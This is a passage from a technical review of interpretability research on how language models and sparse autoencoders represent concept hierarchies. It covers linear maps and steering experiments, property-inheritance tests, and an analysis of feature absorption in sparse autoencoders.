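These tests support the claims that Gemma's output vectors follow the tree and that a simple formula for word counts predicts their broad arrangement. They are also better evidence about the hierarchy than right angles are, because an invented parent such as "zorp" should not reproduce the order of the splits.

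The fitted formula also produced the artificial vectors in which Nava and Wyart found approximate right angles between a parent's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's. The cosines varied more than Gemma's and were not exactly zero, even though the artificial vectors contain no noise. So an approximate right angle doesn't have to be an exact one altered by noise.

This experiment shows that tree-shaped similarities are enough to produce the right angles, without any assumption about steering. It doesn't show that raw word counts produce them, because the formula takes distances in WordNet as its input, which builds the tree into the artificial vectors. Only the rate at which similarity falls comes from text. Averaging over a parent's words also pushes the cosines towards zero anyway, so the right angles are not strong evidence for either explanation.

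### Function or statistics?

Park and colleagues derive the geometry from how concept vectors should behave, but they don't explain why training would produce such vectors. Nava and Wyart derive it from the text a model learns from, which explains why similar vectors would appear but not whether the model uses them. The two explanations are compatible. Nava and Wyart conclude that the arrangement may be useful but that its usefulness doesn't cause it. Their results show only that usefulness isn't needed to explain the arrangement of the output vectors.

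The predictions differ on typicality. Under the functional argument, the projections of "robin" and "ostrich" on the vector for bird should differ only by random scatter. If the geometry comes from statistics, words that share more contexts with other birds, as "robin" may, should have larger projections, much as typical items have larger values in the theory of Saxe and colleagues. Researchers could check this in existing models by comparing each word's projection with its word counts or with people's ratings of typicality.

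Word pairs whose co-occurrence in text doesn't match their distance in the taxonomy would be even more useful. "Dog" and "leash" often appear together, but WordNet places them far apart, under animals and artefacts. The theory of Nava and Wyart averages over such cases. If a language model's vectors follow the actual co-occurrence counts, including these exceptions, statistics explain the geometry well. If the vectors follow the tree more closely than the counts do, the model must have learned the hierarchy from something else, such as longer patterns in text or the demands of answering questions.

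Karkada and colleagues removed all sentences in which two months appeared together from the training text, and the months still formed a circle in word vectors of moderate dimension. They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the seasons. January and February both appear near words for snow and cold, so their vectors stay close even if the two never appear together. "Dog" and "mammal" would presumably stay close in the same way, through words such as "fur" and "breed", so deleting every sentence that contains both would probably be a weak test of the statistical explanation.

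So if the geometry survived, that wouldn't count against the statistical explanation. To test the explanation, researchers would have to change the contexts of many words at once. They could train small models on text in which whales appear in the contexts of fish, while a few sentences still state that whales are mammals. If the statistical explanation is right, the vector for "whale" should move towards the fish, even in a model that correctly answers that a whale is a mammal.

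## Do the inner layers of language models encode and use the hierarchy?

Most of the evidence so far comes from unembedding vectors, which a model uses only at the last step. If a model relies on whales being mammals when it answers a question, it has to do so earlier, in its inner layers. Researchers can read a concept's parent category from the activations in these layers fairly well, and they can often change the model's answer by editing those activations. The evidence that the levels form one connected hierarchy is weaker, and models seem to confuse belonging to a category with resembling it.

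### A linear map from child to parent

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Masaki Sakata and colleagues studied four open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and five hierarchies: organisms, locations, persons, organizations and research topics. A typical organism chain runs from panther to Carnivora to mammal. The locations are linked by part-of, a different relation from is-a. The researchers kept only the links that a model got right in a multiple-choice test, which rules out missing knowledge as the reason for any failure to find a link in the activations.

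Each prompt contained five worked examples, then an item and a list of possible parents. Let s be the activation at the last token of the child's name in one layer, and o the average activation over the parent's name in a later layer. In Llama 3.1 8B these were layers 12 and 21 of 32. With the rest of the prompt held fixed, the layers in between turn s into o. This computation isn't linear, but it is nearly linear for small changes, and a table called the Jacobian records their effects. If raising the second number in s by 0.01 raises the fifth number in o by 0.03, the Jacobian's entry for that pair is 3. Sakata and colleagues averaged the Jacobians of eight examples to get a linear map:

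o ≈ Ws + b

They estimated a separate W and b for every domain and level, so the map from dolphin to Cetacea (whales and dolphins) differs from the map from Cetacea to mammal.

To get a vector for a parent, they ran the map backwards:

v = average of W†(o − b) over the parent's examples, rescaled to length 1

Here W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only its strongest directions. The result lies in the same space as the children's activations and points to where a typical child of that parent should be. To identify a child's parent, the researchers chose the parent whose vector had the largest dot product with the child's activation. To steer the model, they subtracted the true parent's vector from the child's activation at every layer and added another parent's vector. They counted the steering as successful if the new parent became more probable than the true one.

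The maps were tested on branches not used to estimate them. For example, the location maps were estimated on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested on Asia and Africa. The vector for a test parent still came from activations at that parent's name. Since the name follows one of the parent's children in the prompt, the vector may also contain some information about the children.

### How well reading and steering work

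Sakata and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. The first uses the average activation of a parent's children as the parent's vector. The second is a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that computes the best boundary between one parent's children and all others. It can't predict parents that are missing from its training data, so the researchers trained it on some of the test data. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B as proportions.

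| Domain | Reading: average | Reading: SVM | Reading: map | Steering: average | Steering: SVM | Steering: map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Locations | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Persons | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Organizations | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Research topics | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

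The map was best at reading in all 20 combinations of model and domain, and best at steering in 18. Two controls rule out trivial explanations. Shuffling the correct answers among parents of the same level and domain reduced reading accuracy to below 0.02, and steering Llama 3.1 8B in random directions of the same length almost never worked. The criterion for steering is lenient, though, and the intended parent became the top answer in only 31% of cases.

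Both exceptions came from Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four models. One was organisms, where steering with the map worked only 12% of the time, compared with 15% for simple averages. Sakata and colleagues suggest that this model may not encode the information behind its predictions linearly. But the results also depended heavily on the prompt. When they replaced the multiple-choice question with plain statements of the form "X is a Y", the map's success rate on organisms in Qwen3 14B rose to 47%, though simple averages did slightly better, at 54%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate over all domains rose from 56% to 80% for the map and from 16% to 55% for simple averages. One possible reason is that a model answering a multiple-choice question also relies on its activations for the listed options, which steering doesn't change.

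*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compares the activations of about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence with their activations in sentences about, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. Each word's activation shifted in its own direction, and the most common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. So the inner layers have no single vector for "dog", and a vector estimated with one kind of prompt may work poorly with another.

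### Different subspaces with a similar structure

Scores were highest when the inverse map kept about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of 3,072 to 5,120 in the full activations. Sakata and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy occupies a relatively small subspace. The exact number depends partly on the method. Inverting a map magnifies its weakest directions, where an estimate from eight examples is least reliable, so scores may peak where further dimensions would add more noise than signal.

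The subspaces also differ between domains. A map estimated on one domain often still identified parent concepts in another, but steering with it worked much less well, and almost never worked for some pairs of domains. A vector can be accurate enough to pick the right parent from a list even if it points mostly along directions that later layers don't use.

Sakata and colleagues nevertheless report that the domains are organised in a similar way, which is less contradictory than it sounds. Suppose a model uses the first three coordinates for animals and the last three for places:

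dog = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
cat = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0)
France = (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0)
Germany = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1)

Dog and cat have a cosine of 0.5, as do France and Germany, so the two pairs are separated by the same angle. But the direction that changes dog to cat has no effect on the difference between France and Germany.

The researchers compared whole domains by expanding a ball around every concept vector and recording the ball sizes at which clusters merged and loops appeared or closed. The average distance between these records was 1.88 for two hierarchical domains and 4.87 for a hierarchical domain and nouns taken from ordinary texts, such as film reviews.

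This comparison is weaker evidence than the steering results. The hierarchical vectors were averages that had gone through the inverse map and been rescaled to length 1, while the nouns' vectors came directly from the model. The processing alone could make the hierarchical domains resemble one another. A better control would sort unrelated nouns into invented categories and process them the same way.

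### Dolphins among the fish

In Llama 3.1 8B, the method correctly placed dolphins in Cetacea, but at the next level it gave fish instead of mammal. For Leping, a city in China, the first step incorrectly gave India, but the later steps correctly gave Eastern Asia and Asia.

These broken chains don't test transitivity, because each step is a separate prediction with its own map and its own child as the input. The apparent error about dolphins is therefore an error about Cetacea. With an accuracy of 0.72 per link, as for organisms, only about half of two-link chains would be entirely right if the errors were independent. Testing transitivity would mean skipping the middle level and checking whether the vector for mammal also picks out the activation for "dolphin".

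In the dolphin case, if the vector for Cetacea were the vector for mammal plus a part of its own, a good readout should have found the mammal part. Llama had correctly answered that Cetacea are mammals, because the data included only links that it had answered correctly. The fault therefore lies either in the readout or in the assumption of a nested sum. An attribute code, which can place a whale near a shark, would explain the mistake. One example can't settle this, and it would be more informative to know whether the errors are concentrated among atypical members such as whales, bats and penguins.

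Earlier work by Lin and Ng, described in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), tested transitivity in BERT more directly. A classifier judged from two words' activations whether one was a kind of the other. When it was right about both links of a chain, it was right about the link between the two ends in about 80% of cases. However, its training data included such indirect links, so it could have learned transitivity from them instead of finding it in BERT. Cao and colleagues argue for training on direct links alone. In their own tests of several types of language model, the activations reflected properties such as asymmetry and transitivity only moderately well. These classifiers also depend heavily on familiar words. In a study of BERT by Ravichander and colleagues, accuracy was above 0.90 when only the broader word was new to the classifier,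 but below 0.60, close to chance, when both words were new.

Sakata and colleagues also edited only the direct parent and checked the effect on higher levels. Moving Tokyo from Japan to France should also change the model's answer about the continent, while moving it to China should not. They report that edits can produce both results, but that success varied by domain and model. This is better evidence of a connected hierarchy than reading each level separately. It still doesn't require a nested sum, because later layers could retrieve the continent from the edited country, much as Quillian's program followed links.

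### Right angles at every layer

Shang and colleagues looked for the geometry in the inner layers of 25 vision models and 19 language models. The vectors for a parent concept and its child had an average cosine of 0.72. The step from parent to child was almost perpendicular to the parent, and the steps from a parent to two of its children had a cosine of about −0.30. These patterns held at every layer.

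These numbers say less about the models than they seem to. As with the word lists earlier, averaging over overlapping members tends to produce right angles by itself. It can account for the −0.30 as well. When a parent is the average of its k children, the steps to them add up to zero. If those steps are equally long and equally similar to each other, the cosine between any two of them is

−1/(k − 1)

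For any four children, this value is −0.33. It would be 0 in the simple nested sum, where dog and cat each have their own perpendicular part.

The control, which replaced the parent with a random concept, is more informative. The steps from the random concept to two siblings had a cosine of 0.73, whereas unrelated concept vectors of equal length would give 0.5. This implies a cosine of about 0.46 between the siblings themselves, so siblings resemble each other in the inner layers, as they do among Gemma's unembedding vectors.

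Averaging also can't explain the similarity between different models. Shang and colleagues rotated one model's activations to align with another's and compared the steps between concepts, such as from cat to dog. For pairs of language models, the average cosine between corresponding steps was 0.91. Untrained networks showed almost no similarity. The models have evidently learned similar relations among concepts, but those relations need not form a tree.

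Languages also form a small hierarchy, with families as parents. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) covers four Germanic and four Romance languages in three models. The four languages of each family formed a tetrahedron roughly perpendicular to the direction for the family. This result again concerns whitened unembedding vectors, and four points almost always form a tetrahedron. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening in a space with many dimensions can make concepts look perpendicular, so they focus more on the exceptions, which matched known similarities between languages. For instance, the direction from Italian to Portuguese also partly separated French texts from Spanish ones. A plain tree cannot represent this because it treats all Romance languages as equally close.

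### Inheritance through taxonomy or similarity

Hierarchies are useful partly because facts about a category carry over to its members. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) mentions that Macaw, an older question-answering model, answered that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but also that sparrows do not have feet. *COMPS* (2022) tested such knowledge with pairs of sentences, for example one that says a robin can fly and one that says a penguin can. With real properties, though, it is hard to tell whether a model inferred that robins can fly from a fact about birds or learned it directly from its training text.

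Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, therefore used an invented property. They told four instruction-tuned models that, for example, birds are "daxable" and asked whether robins are too. Half of their 4,032 pairs consisted of a category and one of its members. The other half consisted of a category and a non-member that was either very similar to it or very dissimilar. One of their two similarity measures was based on people's choices of the odd one out among three things. By this measure, a bee (0.92) is more similar to the category bird than a penguin is (0.82).

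With pairs chosen by this measure, the models' answers matched the taxonomy in 79% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The answers depended mostly on taxonomy, but similarity also affected them. The models were more confident that a property carried over to a member when the member was similar to the category. "Yes" was also more likely for similar non-members than for dissimilar ones, but only Llama 3 8B favoured "yes" on average for the similar ones.

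Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the activations that carries the judgement "B is a kind of A". They trained a method to find a subspace whose contents could be swapped between prompts. For example, moving the contents from a prompt about birds and robins into a prompt about birds and orchids should change the answer from "no" to "yes". The swap worked best around the last token of the second noun, in layer 10 of Mistral 7B and layers 10 to 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Across the four models, swaps had the expected effect in 80% to 85% of cases, but in only 63% to 67% of the hard cases, which involved dissimilar members or similar non-members.

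They conclude that models' representations of taxonomy and similarity are entangled. The drop could also have a simpler cause. The models' ordinary answers are probably less accurate on the hard cases too, and the test counts a swap as correct only if the new answer follows the taxonomy. Either way, it is hard to find a component for category membership that works equally well for robins and penguins.

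*Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) studied how this kind of inference develops during training. The researchers arranged eight invented entities with nonsense names in a tree with three levels of branching. Entities on the same branch shared properties, but the text never named the branches. The researchers mixed statements of these properties into the ordinary training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models, and these statements made up about 2% to 4% of the tokens. They also gave one entity an extra property and checked whether the model would extend it to that entity's sibling.

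The models did so more readily than they extended properties from other branches. When the researchers left out the shared properties, the difference disappeared. Clustering the activations of a middle layer recovered the full tree in OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it in Pythia 160M. These results, from transformers trained mostly on ordinary text, support Saxe and colleagues' prediction that shared properties are enough to produce a tree. But they don't separate taxonomy from similarity, because entities closer in the tree also shared more properties.

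The effect was weaker in larger models with the same amount of data. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise individual facts quickly, which makes grouping the entities less necessary, and the larger Pythia models did memorise the facts faster. The grouping also faded once the statements stopped appearing in training. When a prompt repeatedly assigned properties to the entities according to a different grouping, Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B began to assign new properties by that grouping instead of the one they had learned in training.

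## What do sparse autoencoders do with a synthetic hierarchy?

In the experiments on inner layers, researchers started with a list of concepts and looked for a direction to match each one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) should find the directions without a list. Researchers test this on artificial activations whose true features they know. When the features form a hierarchy, an SAE often learns a latent for "dog" that also contains the animal direction, and a latent for "animal" that doesn't activate on dogs. This failure, called absorption, happens because training favors having few active latents. But on some synthetic data, SAEs hardly find the true features at all, with or without a hierarchy.

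### How to generate the data

In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first choose at random which features fire. They draw a number for each feature from a bell curve, and the feature fires if its number is above a threshold set by how common the feature should be. The numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to fire together for reasons unrelated to the tree. A firing feature's strength is usually around 4 or 5. They then apply the tree, so that a child can't fire without its parent and siblings can't fire together. Finally, they multiply the strength of each child still firing by the ratio of its parent's strength to the parent's average strength.

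Suppose one draw gives animal a strength of 6, mammal 4, bird 5 and oak 4, while plant is inactive. Oak is set to zero because its parent, plant, is inactive. Mammal and bird can't both be active, so one is chosen at random, in this case mammal. If animal has an average strength of 5, it is 1.2 times as strong as usual here, so mammal rises from 4 to 4.8. The activation is 6 times the animal direction plus 4.8 times the mammal direction, plus the constant.

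A child feature can fire only when its parent does, so drawing it at its intended overall rate would make it too rare. If dog should fire in 5% of samples and its parent, mammal, fires in 20%, drawing dog at a rate of 5% would leave it active in only 1%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore divide the child's intended rate by the parent's, which gives 25% for dog. They also correct for siblings that prevent each other from firing, and put the most common features at the top of the trees so that no child is more common than its parent.

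This recipe defines a hierarchy only by which features fire together. *Tree SAE* (2026) argues that such a firing pattern is necessary but not sufficient for a parent–child relation between the latents of a real SAE. If it were sufficient, a latent that fires on nearly everything would count as the parent of many unrelated latents.

### Scores on the benchmark

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs, each with 4,096 latents, on this data. They matched each latent to the true feature with the most similar direction, then tested how well the latent detected that feature. Their main score, F1, combines precision (the share of the latent's firings that are correct) and recall (the share of the feature's firings that the latent detects).

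The Matryoshka SAE, whose first latents must also work without the rest, had the best F1 score, about 0.88 out of 1. Simple linear classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. So the activations contain linearly readable information that the SAEs fail to extract. Allowing more latents to be active at once raised recall but lowered precision.

Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best, but their latents matched the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, reconstruction improved further while the latents matched the features even less well, because these SAEs used accidental overlaps between directions.

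These scores don't show how much of the shortfall comes from the hierarchy, because the features also overlap and correlate, and they outnumber the latents four to one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they expect a real language model to have more features than an SAE has latents. They also tried trees with six levels below the root instead of three, and the ranking of the designs stayed broadly the same. A much smaller experiment is better for isolating the effect of a hierarchy.

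### Four features and four latents

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes such an experiment with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature fired in 25% of samples and the other three in 5% each, always at a strength of 1. The SAE had four latents, one for each feature. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

The researchers then made one of the rare features, which we can call dog, fire only when the common feature, animal, did. They kept dog's overall rate at 5%. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features. The animal latent still had the right dictionary vector, but it no longer fired when dog was present. The dog latent's dictionary vector now pointed along the sum of the animal and dog directions, so it supplied both parts by itself.

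This animal latent misses a fifth of all animals, since dogs make up 5 of every 25 samples with an animal. It never fires when no animal is present, so a researcher who inspected only the inputs that activate it could easily conclude that it detects animals in general.

### Why absorption is cheaper

Many SAEs are trained with a penalty on the sum of the latents' strengths. Their dictionary vectors usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty just by making the vectors longer and the strengths smaller. Let a and d be the perpendicular directions for animal and dog, each of length 1. The activation for a dog is a + d, and there are two ways to rebuild it exactly:

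separate latents: a + d = 1 × a + 1 × d, with a cost of 1 + 1 = 2
one joint latent: a + d = √2 × (a + d)/√2, with a cost of √2, or about 1.41

Both are equally accurate, so only the penalty separates them. In the four-feature experiment, 20% of samples contain an animal that isn't a dog and 5% contain a dog. The average cost per sample for these two features is

separate: 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30
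absorbed: 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27

When the two features are independent, separate latents are the better solution, because three quarters of the samples with dog don't contain animal. A joint latent would add an unwanted animal part to those samples, and no latent could remove it, since strengths can't be negative. The SAE also has no spare latent for samples that contain both features.

Training can reach absorption gradually. Suppose the dog latent's vector points along d + δa, where δ runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. The dog latent then supplies a share δ of the animal part and the animal latent supplies the rest, so the cost for a dog is

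(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

The penalty is 2 when δ is 0, about 1.62 when δ is 0.5, and 1.41 when δ is 1. Every small step towards absorption lowers it, so nothing keeps the SAE at the correct solution. Chanin and colleagues proved the same for dictionary vectors whose length can vary, where the penalty is 2 − δ and falls from 2 to 1.

Combining the parts of a concept into one latent reduces the sparsity penalty more in deeper trees. A golden retriever's representation has four perpendicular parts of length 1, for animal, mammal, dog and golden retriever. If each part has its own latent, the penalty is 4. A single latent with the dictionary vector (½, ½, ½, ½) needs a strength of 2, so the penalty is 2. For n levels, the penalties are n with separate latents and √n with a single latent.

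Some SAEs limit the number of active latents instead of penalising their strengths. Representing a golden retriever with a separate latent for each of the four concepts then uses four of the allowed latents, while representing all four concepts with one latent frees three for other features. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in this kind of SAE.

If absorption is complete at every level, the four dictionary vectors point along e1, e1 + e2, e1 + e2 + e3 and e1 + e2 + e3 + e4. These are the vectors of the nested sum, so the cosines between neighbouring dictionary vectors are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87, even though the generator's directions are perpendicular. The SAE learns a vector for each whole concept instead of one for each part. This may suit a researcher who wants a vector for dogs, but not one who wants a detector for animals. Researchers also can't conclude from similar dictionary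 vectors for a parent and child that the network's own features for them are similar.

### No stable place for a parent and child

The calculation so far assumed perpendicular features, but Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved a more general result. If one latent fires only when another does, the dictionary can't be optimal, whatever the angle θ between their two vectors. Let z be the child latent's strength on an input and m its average strength. In an optimal dictionary, −cos θ must lie within the range of

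(z − m)/m

over the inputs on which the parent latent is silent. For two independent latents that are usually silent, this range is wide enough to allow any angle. A child latent is always silent when its parent is, so z is 0 and the expression is always −1. Then cos θ must be 1, which would make the two vectors identical.

Absorption avoids the problem because the two latents no longer fire together. Another stable outcome is feature splitting, in which the SAE has separate latents for labradors, poodles and other breeds but none for dogs in general. Dorrell treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one latent covers everything that has no latent of its own. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of one latent for Border Collies and another for the remaining three breeds, and proves that hierarchies create solutions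 like this where training can settle.

Adding latents doesn't solve this. Dorrell showed that an extremely wide SAE has an optimal solution with one latent for each data point, because a latent that points directly at an activation always gives a lower loss than several that add up to it. An SAE with enough latents would also split independent features.

Absorption is often partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, a joint vector with fixed proportions no longer fitted every sample, so the parent latent fired weakly to correct the difference. Its activation was 0.22 when both features had a strength of 1, and it did not fire when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. In another test, the child fired without its parent 5% of the time, and the parent latent's activation was 0.67 when both were present.

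SynthSAEBench scales the child's strength with the parent's, which keeps their ratio more nearly constant. Partial absorption also suggests that full absorption should be easier in this data than if the two strengths varied independently.

### The word "short" and the letter S

Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in real language models, using spelling because the right answers are known. "Short" starts with S, so a feature for words that start with S should be present whenever the model processes "short". The hierarchy is based on spelling rather than meaning, but the firing pattern is the same as for dog and animal.

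In an SAE trained on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B (counting from 0), one latent appeared to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most of these words but not on "short", where a latent for variants of "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's dictionary vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for an initial S, about a fifth of the S latent's value. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the S latent usually does.

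Two further tests showed that the model used this contribution. When the researchers switched off the "short" latent, the model became much less confident that the word starts with S. When they first removed the S direction from the latent's vector, switching off the latent had no significant effect.

Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and some trained for the study on small Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents. The study probably underestimates absorption, because its measure counts only cases where the main latents don't activate at all and a single other latent clearly takes their place.

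Dorrell tested whether a real SAE avoids parent–child pairs, as the theory requires. In an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, about 3,700 latents formed 14 million pairs, and none of them was a parent–child pair on the training data. A search for strictly nested latents would therefore have found none, even if GPT-2 small represents both dogs and animals. Some nested pairs appeared when Dorrell ran the same SAE on French and German text or on computer code.

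In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) also report absorption in SAEs trained on visual data. Besides complete absorption, they describe a soft form in which the parent latent weakens as the child latent strengthens. Both forms damaged the hierarchies the SAEs learned, so the problem isn't limited to spelling or text.

### When children collapse into their parent

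Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, tested absorption on WordNet families, but they use the word to mean almost the opposite of what Chanin and colleagues mean. Chanin and colleagues use it for cases where the dog latent takes over the animal direction and the animal latent stops firing, whereas Zhang and colleagues use it for cases where the children's latents disappear and a single latent for their shared direction remains. Evidence for one outcome is not evidence for the other, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge when they list three meanings of the term.

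They worked out when this collapse is cheaper than keeping the children apart. Each child's vector is a shared parent direction of length 1 plus a perpendicular part of length α that belongs only to that child. If k children are active at once and each active latent costs λ, then

cost with one latent per child = λk
cost with only a parent latent = λ + α²k

The parent latent costs less in sparsity but loses the children's own parts, which adds an error of α²k. The two costs are equal at

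λ = α²k/(k − 1)

Zhang and colleagues call this threshold the phase boundary. With α² = 0.25 and three active children, it is at λ = 0.375. At λ = 0.3, the loss is 0.9 with separate children and 1.05 with the parent alone, so the children stay separate. At λ = 0.5, the losses are 1.5 and 1.25, so the children collapse into the parent.

When only one child is active, using the parent latent is never better, because it doesn't reduce the number of active latents and it adds an error. The theory therefore predicts no collapse in data like SynthSAEBench, where siblings are never active together. It also leaves out latents for combinations of children, such as dog plus cat, which would lower the loss further but require a very large dictionary.

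The predicted boundary was within 15% of the observed transition in all 30 synthetic settings. But Zhang and colleagues calculated the loss for each strategy directly in that test, without training any SAEs, so the agreement mainly confirms that a typical value of k can be used in place of one that varies. When they trained SAEs, these switched strategies close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the SAEs kept latents for both the parent and the children's own parts.

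For real data, they used public SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model. They measured how closely the dictionary vectors matched each family's shared direction and subtracted the average match for its children. This gap should be smaller in families with a higher estimated boundary. After controlling for family size, its correlation with the boundary was −0.68 in layer 6 and −0.93 in layer 11. In held-out families, the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. Families with randomly swapped children did not reproduce these correlations.

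These correlations show that the dictionaries reflect real WordNet families, but they are weak evidence for the formula. The estimated boundary uses family size in place of the number of active children. Once family size is controlled for, the main remaining variable is α, which measures how much the children differ. The result then shows only that dictionary vectors match the shared direction better when the children are more alike, which would probably be true of many methods that fit the same activations.

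Zhang and colleagues had also preregistered a different test, based on how often one latent was the strongest for all members of a family. They predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower and found +0.41, which they attributed to the effect of family size on their measure. They developed the other measure afterwards, but fixed it before looking at the held-out families. In a final experiment, adding the parent's direction to the model's activations made the parent word slightly more likely, but adding a child's direction had the same median effect, so the experiment doesn't reveal a separate component for the parent.

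### SAEs that find almost none of the features

Absorption requires an SAE to have found something close to the true features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports that SAEs may not get that close. The experiment is based on an open problem in a mathematical research agenda, which is to determine when SAEs recover nested features and when they merge them.

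Plascencia placed 256 features in 64 dimensions and grouped them into 128 pairs. A chosen share of the pairs was nested, meaning that one feature fired only when the other did. An SAE counted as successful if every feature had its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95. No SAE succeeded in 200 training runs that followed the specified procedure, or in 3,300 more that used a faster standard one. By the study's definition, none merged two features either. A third of the faster runs could not have succeeded, because those SAEs had only 128 latents for 256 features.

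The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but in every setting, at most about 5% of features had a matching latent. Nesting made little difference, with the best settings matching 4.6% of features when no pairs were nested and 4.5% when all were. However, nested children were 32 times rarer than other features, so the experiment can't separate the effects of nesting and rarity.

Crowding is one possible reason for the failure. When directions are random, an absent feature still gets a false reading, typically about the length of the activation divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. The table compares this false reading with the strength of features that are present. It includes data from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which put 3,200 features with no hierarchy into 100 dimensions.

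| Data | Typical false reading | Typical true strength | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 1.0 | 4 to 5 | 0.2 |
| Plascencia | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features in the most crowded data, while three other designs recovered almost nothing from the same data. The TopK SAE allows a fixed number of active latents for each input, which Korznikov and colleagues had set to 20, the true average.

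Plascencia's SAEs had a penalty on the strengths of latents but no quota on how many could be active. In the 200 runs, they used on average between about 75 and 125 active latents per activation, although only about 8 features or fewer were present. With more active latents than the space's 64 dimensions, an SAE can rebuild activations accurately from directions that have little to do with the true features. The result is therefore a reason for caution about this type of SAE at these penalties, but it doesn't show that SAEs in general fail to find features. The Gemma SAE in the "short" example has far fewer active latents than dimensions, about 59 compared with 2,304.

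SAEs can miss most features for reasons other than absorption. When Korznikov and colleagues made some features much rarer than others, as is probably the case in language models, the TopK SAE recovered 43% of all features and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. In a taxonomy, narrow concepts such as golden retriever are rarer than broad ones, so an SAE may miss them even without absorption.

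The usual tests on language models might not reveal such a failure. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These SAEs scored 0.87 for the interpretability of their latents, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. When used to edit the model's answers, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for normal SAEs. The spelling test is more demanding because it compares each latent with labelled words and can reveal which words the latent misses.

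## Can a sparse autoencoder be designed to recover the hierarchy?

The size of an SAE's dictionary affects which levels of a hierarchy it contains. A small dictionary may have one latent for pets, while a larger one has latents for dogs and cats but none for what they share. Researchers have tried to keep both levels by changing the training loss, by letting one latent control others, and by choosing the active latents one at a time. The first two methods reduce absorption, but the third led to more absorption than a plain SAE in a test on a language model. There is also an argument that a plain SAE recovers both levels without these changes if it is large and can use enough latents at once.

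### How a parent can disappear and return

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make this argument for plain SAEs. They assume a model builds its vectors from a fixed set of basic features, or atoms, with only a few present at a time. One of their examples has atoms for pet, dog and cat. If these are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), a text about a dog has the activation (1, 1, 0) and a text about a cat has (1, 0, 1).

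With one latent for this family, the best dictionary vector points along (2, 1, 1). Its largest component is pet, and the latent fires on both texts. With two latents, the best vectors are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), so each text needs only one latent and no latent fires on all pets. With three latents, the SAE can learn pet, dog and cat separately.

With these numbers, the third latent doesn't help, because two latents already rebuild both activations exactly. It becomes useful when the strengths vary independently. A text with pet at strength 2 and dog at strength 1 has the activation (2, 1, 0), which isn't a multiple of (1, 1, 0). To rebuild it, the SAE needs separate pet and dog latents and a quota that allows both to be active.

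Peng and colleagues proved that, under such conditions, SAEs of increasing size recover more and more atoms, starting with the most common. The proof extends to families with a parent and two children, but there it covers only when the latents fire. Their directions remain uncertain because, for any λ of 0 or more,

p × pet + d × dog = (p + λd) × pet + d × (dog − λ × pet)

where p and d are the strengths of pet and dog. Both sides use two latents that fire on the same texts. Even a successful SAE therefore can't show whether the model's own direction for dog is perpendicular to its direction for pet.

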